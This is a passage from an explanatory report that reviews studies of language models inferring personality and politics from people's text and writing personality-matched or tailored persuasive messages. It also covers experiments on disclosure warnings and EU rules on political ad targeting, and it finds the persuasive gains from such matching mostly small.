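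One of their findings is hard to reconcile with the argument about profiling errors. Inferring people's values from nationality or ethnic background is crude, yet its average effect of 0.14 was not significantly smaller than the 0.17 for direct measurement. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues found this surprising and suggested that other differences between the studies might have hidden the advantage of measuring people directly. Alternatively, group membership may matter in its own right. Korean readers might prefer an ad about family because it resembles the ads they are used to, whatever their personal values. The GroenLinks result could have a similar explanation if the algorithm in effect grouped people by writing style.

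## Personality-matched messages written by language models

Psychological targeting used to require slow, skilled work. Researchers had to train a program on data from many people who had also taken a personality test, and copywriters had to write a separate ad for each personality. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, can do both jobs from a written instruction. In an experiment from *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, ChatGPT wrote a sneaker ad for each participant from a two-sentence prompt. One prompt asked for an ad for someone "disorganized and careless" and told the model not to mention those traits.

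When versions are this cheap to write, matching could be worthwhile for a party even if the gain were too small to cover the cost of copywriters. But the model still has to infer the trait accurately, and the matched message has to persuade people more than the best generic one, which a language model can also write.

### Inferring personality from text

In an early test summarized in *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026), Peters and Matz asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to infer Big Five traits from Facebook posts without training examples. The models' estimates correlated with self-reports at 0.29 to 0.33. In *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models* (2025), Marengo, Montag and Settanni gave GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro two years of Facebook posts by 1,214 Italians. When they combined many estimates from both models, the correlation with a ten-item questionnaire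 was 0.27 for extraversion and 0.31 for openness.

A correlation of 0.27 puts about 59 percent of people on the correct side of the median, by the formula in the previous section. That is almost the same as the 58 percent for the small model trained on Reddit comments. The main advantage of the larger models was that nobody had to train them for the task.

The two models' estimates matched each other far better than they matched the participants' own answers. Their estimates of extraversion correlated at 0.83, so random error can't explain most of the gap between estimates and answers. Both sets of estimates probably reflect how a person comes across on Facebook, which may differ from how that person answers a questionnaire. If ads work by fitting someone's online manner, these estimates could be more useful than 0.27 suggests, but Marengo and colleagues didn't test any ads.

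Longer and more personal text has not reliably helped language models infer personality. Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025), in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, gave GPT-4.1 mini, a Llama model and a DeepSeek model interviews in which American adults talked about recent experiences. None of the resulting estimates of extraversion correlated with self-reports above 0.15. Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models*, got weak results from GPT-5 mini on the same interviews, but much better ones after training GPT-4.1 mini on the transcripts and questionnaire scores of 80 percent of the 518 participants. On the other 20 percent, the better of two training runs reached correlations of 0.72 for conscientiousness and 0.63 for agreeableness. Results for extraversion varied more between the two runs.

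These high figures may not carry over to voters. The participants came from five studies, of firefighters, people with multiple sclerosis, injured people, students and other adults, and each study asked different interview questions. A trained model could recognize a firefighter and predict the average firefighter's score, which would raise the correlation even if the model couldn't distinguish one firefighter from another. A campaign would also need questionnaire scores for the training group and a lot of text from each voter, since the interviews averaged almost 3,000 words.

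In *RealCompanion* (2026), the agent systems Claude, Codex and Antigravity built profiles of people from long records of real conversations, and matched 62 to 74 percent of the Big Five levels in the reference profiles. Every error was off by one level. These percentages aren't comparable to a correlation of 0.3. If most people are near the middle of a trait, a system that always guessed the middle level would often be right too.

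*Mind Reading or Misreading?* (2025) describes a test in which correlations also varied with the kind of conversation. They averaged about 0.44 to 0.45 when the conversation served as a personality assessment and were lowest when the model acted as an assistant. A company that runs a chatbot could steer conversations towards revealing questions, which a party buying ads on a social network could not do.

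Language models seem better at inferring politics than personality. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, had GPT-4o infer whether people were Republicans or Democrats from their posts on non-political topics. It scored 0.80 on Reddit and about 0.69 on a debating site, on a measure of accuracy where guessing gives 0.5. The Reddit score probably overstates the model's ability, because the researchers chose users whose comments were popular in strongly partisan communities. Even so, a party would probably gain more from inferring people's politics than from estimating their extraversion, because agreement with an ad's content mattered much more than its style in Decker and Krämer's German experiment.

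### Ads matched to openness and extraversion

Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, ran four studies on openness with British participants. For the first two, they took ten real political ads from Facebook and used the Reddit model to score how well each text should appeal to people high in openness. Participants rated the ads' persuasiveness from 1 to 5 and filled in an openness questionnaire. The researchers then calculated how far each person's openness was from each ad's, in standard deviations. In the other two studies, GPT-3 or an early version of ChatGPT rewrote real ads in two versions, one for people high in openness and one for people low in it. The researchers used the ten pairs whose versions differed most.

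| Ads | Participants | Change in rating per standard deviation of distance | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ads | 440 | −0.07 | −0.09 to −0.05 |
| Real ads, repeated | 804 | −0.08 | −0.10 to −0.07 |
| GPT-3 | 803 | −0.01 (not significant) | −0.02 to 0.00 |
| ChatGPT | 804 | −0.03 | −0.04 to −0.02 |

The negative numbers mean that people found an ad less persuasive the further it was from their own level of openness. GPT-3 may have failed because its two versions of each ad were too alike. Across all the ads it rewrote, the versions' openness scores differed by only 0.07 standard deviations, compared with 0.51 for ChatGPT.

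The real ads promoted different causes, and people high in openness tend to be more liberal, so the larger effect for those ads may be due mostly to political agreement rather than style. ChatGPT wrote two versions of the same message, which is a better test of matching, and the effect of matching those versions was less than half as large. None of the four studies included a generic ad for comparison.

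Simchon and colleagues argued that even small effects could matter in an election. They simulated 100,000 responses and counted people as persuaded if their rating passed 3, the midpoint of the scale. Replacing a typical mismatch with a perfect match raised the number persuaded by 2,490.

A rough calculation shows where such a number comes from. A person and an ad are typically about one standard deviation apart, so a perfect match would raise ratings by about 0.08 points if the effect is as large as for the real ads. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) used a similar scale, and individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.26. Shifting a bell curve of that width by 0.08 moves about 2.5 percent of it past the midpoint, or 2,500 people per 100,000. With ChatGPT's coefficient of 0.03, the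 same calculation gives fewer than 1,000.

The more serious objection is that nobody in the simulation changed their views or their vote. A voter can call a rival party's ad persuasive and still vote against that party. Simchon and colleagues defended their measure by citing a meta-analysis in which ratings of persuasiveness correlated at 0.41 with attitudes or intentions. Carrella and colleagues pointed to a longer experiment in which anti-vaping ads that people rated as more persuasive left them less susceptible to vaping later. But they acknowledged the critics' reply that an ad may persuade the people who rate it highly even if the ads with the highest average ratings aren't the most persuasive. Ratings are a reasonable way to screen ads, but they can't be used to estimate how many votes an ad would change.

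*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* tested matching to extraversion with product ads. In the strictest test, 320 people each saw one iPhone ad, written by GPT-3 for either introverts or extraverts. Matching raised ratings of the ad (standardized effect 0.25) but not the price people said they would pay. The same participants also read a political speech about climate change that appealed to either fairness or loyalty, but the researchers matched it to political ideology rather than extraversion. Matching had a similar effect on ratings of the speech (0.23) and no significant effect on the amount people would donate. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a language model can reproduce the Dutch result for extraversion and political ads.

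The experiment with individually written ads did include a generic comparison. ChatGPT wrote ads for 297 people, tailored to each person's most pronounced trait, which the researchers already knew from questionnaires. People who first saw a personalized ad for a weekend in Rome rated it 0.43 points higher on a 7-point scale than others rated a generic one, and were willing to spend $117 more. For sneakers, neither difference was significant. For the generic ads, the researchers asked ChatGPT only for "a short ad", so these may have been much weaker than the best it could write.

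Newer work has not made the pattern much clearer. *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, December 2025) reports two studies. The first tested personalized one-line phone ads written by GPT-3.5, an older model, on 400 participants. People high in openness liked the ad written for them more than other people did, but people high in neuroticism didn't respond better to theirs. Because the study compared different people's reactions to the same ad, the openness result may simply reflect a greater interest in new phones. The second study used newer models and 800 participants, who preferred ads by AI to ads by humans 59 percent of the time, but none of those ads was personalized.

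Xu, Zhou and Zhao (2026), in *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion*, identified one reason for the inconsistent results. In their first study, GPT-4 wrote messages about smartwatches and flu vaccination for people high or low in openness or conscientiousness. Matching worked for only one of the four combinations of trait and topic. The model had changed the arguments as well as the tone. Its smartwatch ad for people low in openness described health data and payments, while the one for people high in openness described art and individuality. Matching worked more reliably when the researchers kept the main product features the same and varied only the style. They also found that some styles suited a topic whatever the reader's personality, such as an extraverted style for a music festival, so an advertiser could use them without profiling anyone.

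### Tailored and generic messages

Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, tested whether tailored messages persuade people more than a good generic message. They asked 8,587 Americans for ten personal attributes, including age, religion, occupation and party. GPT-4 then wrote 200-word messages on four policy issues. Some participants read a message based on their own attributes, some read one based on incorrect attributes, and some read a generic message that the researchers had told the model to make as persuasive as possible. The table shows how many percentage points support rose compared with a control group that read nothing.

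| Issue | Correct attributes | Incorrect attributes | Generic message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 8.03 | 6.37 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.29 | 4.21 | 11.94 |
| Support for NATO | 5.62 | 0.96 | 8.37 |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 0.14 | 1.07 |
| Weighted average | 4.83 | 3.12 | 6.20 |

On average, the tailored messages did no better than the generic ones, and on China and NATO they did significantly worse. Giving GPT-4 nine attributes instead of one made no detectable difference. Hackenburg and Margetts suggested that the model may represent a group's beliefs inaccurately or reduce its members to a stereotype.

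This is compatible with the findings on openness. Simchon and colleagues compared better-matched ads with worse-matched ones. The equivalent in the table is the comparison of correct and incorrect attributes, and the average there also favours the correct ones, although not significantly. It is also easier to raise an ad's rating than to change someone's views on a policy, and a prompt about someone's religion and job may produce clumsier arguments than a prompt about personality. Even if personality matching had the same effect on policy views as on ratings, Hackenburg and Margetts would probably have missed it. ChatGPT's effect of 0.03 points is less than 1 percent of the range of a 5-point scale, and in their experiment a gap of 1.7 percentage points was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

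Researchers were slow to follow this up. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study that explicitly personalized the messages. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured the benefit of personalization much more precisely in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. In their experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. In some conversations, the model was given the person's initial opinion and their explanation of it. The researchers also used such information, along with demographic and political details, to train models and to select the most promising replies. On average across these methods, personalization added 0.43 percentage points to the change in opinion, and no method added more than 1 point.

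For comparison, a basic instruction to be persuasive moved opinions by 8.34 points, and an instruction to use facts and evidence added another 2.29. The 0.43-point gain from personalization may understate the value of adapting to people, because any model in a conversation can respond to what the other person says. The result is still discouraging for personality targeting, because people's own reasons for a political opinion should be more useful to a persuader than their extraversion, and even those reasons added little.

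Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, measured behaviour with real money, although the stakes were only 10 cents. Participants divided a bonus between themselves and six cancer charities after reading a short appeal for each. GPT-4.5 or human writers wrote the appeals, some generic and others tailored to particular combinations of age, gender, politics and religiosity. In the first study, with 658 people, personalized appeals raised no more than generic ones. In the second, with 642, personalized appeals received an average of 13.7 percent of the bonus and generic appeals 11.1 percent, a significant difference. These averages combine appeals by the model and by humans.

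The ratings in the second study suggest that mismatched messages put people off, and that matched ones don't win them over any more than generic ones do. On a 7-point scale, GPT-4.5's personalized appeals scored 4.93 and its generic appeals 4.94, while appeals aimed at a different kind of person scored 4.55. Matching by personality may work differently, but if it follows this pattern, it would not help a campaign, because generic appeals would do just as well.

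### Warnings and the law

Telling people about the targeting seems to do little to reduce its effect. In another experiment from *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, the researchers told some of the 471 participants that an AI had written the ads, and others that it had also tailored them to different personalities. Neither disclosure significantly changed people's preference for ads that matched their traits.

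Carrella and colleagues tested a more prominent warning with real Facebook ads in three studies of 432 to 669 people. They selected participants with especially high or low openness and showed each person ten ads that matched their level of openness and five that didn't. A pop-up covered half of the matching ads until the participant closed it. In the later two studies, the pop-up said the ad appeared to be written in a style tailored to appeal to them, probably because of psychological microtargeting.

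| Study | Advantage of fitting ads without a warning, on a 5-point scale | Reduction with a warning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.215 | 0.026 (not significant) |
| 2a | 0.149 | 0.033 (not significant) |
| 2b | 0.171 | 0.063 |

Carrella and colleagues concluded that the warnings made practically no difference, because the reductions were all within a range they treated as equivalent to zero. But that range extended to 0.126 points, which is most of the advantage of the matched messages. In Study 2b the warning removed more than a third of that advantage. The warnings therefore didn't eliminate the advantage, but they may still have reduced it by a useful amount. Participants also knew that the targeting relied on their answers to earlier surveys, and might have objected more to a company that had secretly analysed their posts. Carrella and colleagues suggested that some may even have taken the warning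 as a recommendation.

Article 18 of Regulation (EU) 2024/900, on the transparency and targeting of political advertising, also restricts how online campaigns can use personal data to target ads. The data controller must have collected the data from the person concerned, that person must have explicitly and separately consented to its use for political advertising, and the targeting must not involve profiling with special categories of data, which include political opinions, religious beliefs and health.

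Personality is not one of these categories, so the regulation doesn't ban personality targeting outright. A party could probably estimate the extraversion of supporters who had given it their posts and agreed to this use. Cambridge Analytica's approach would fail the first two conditions, because much of its data was about friends of the people who took the quiz. Language models make the third condition harder to apply, because ordinary posts can reveal political opinions as well as personality. A campaign that uses a model to infer personality may end up using political opinions too.
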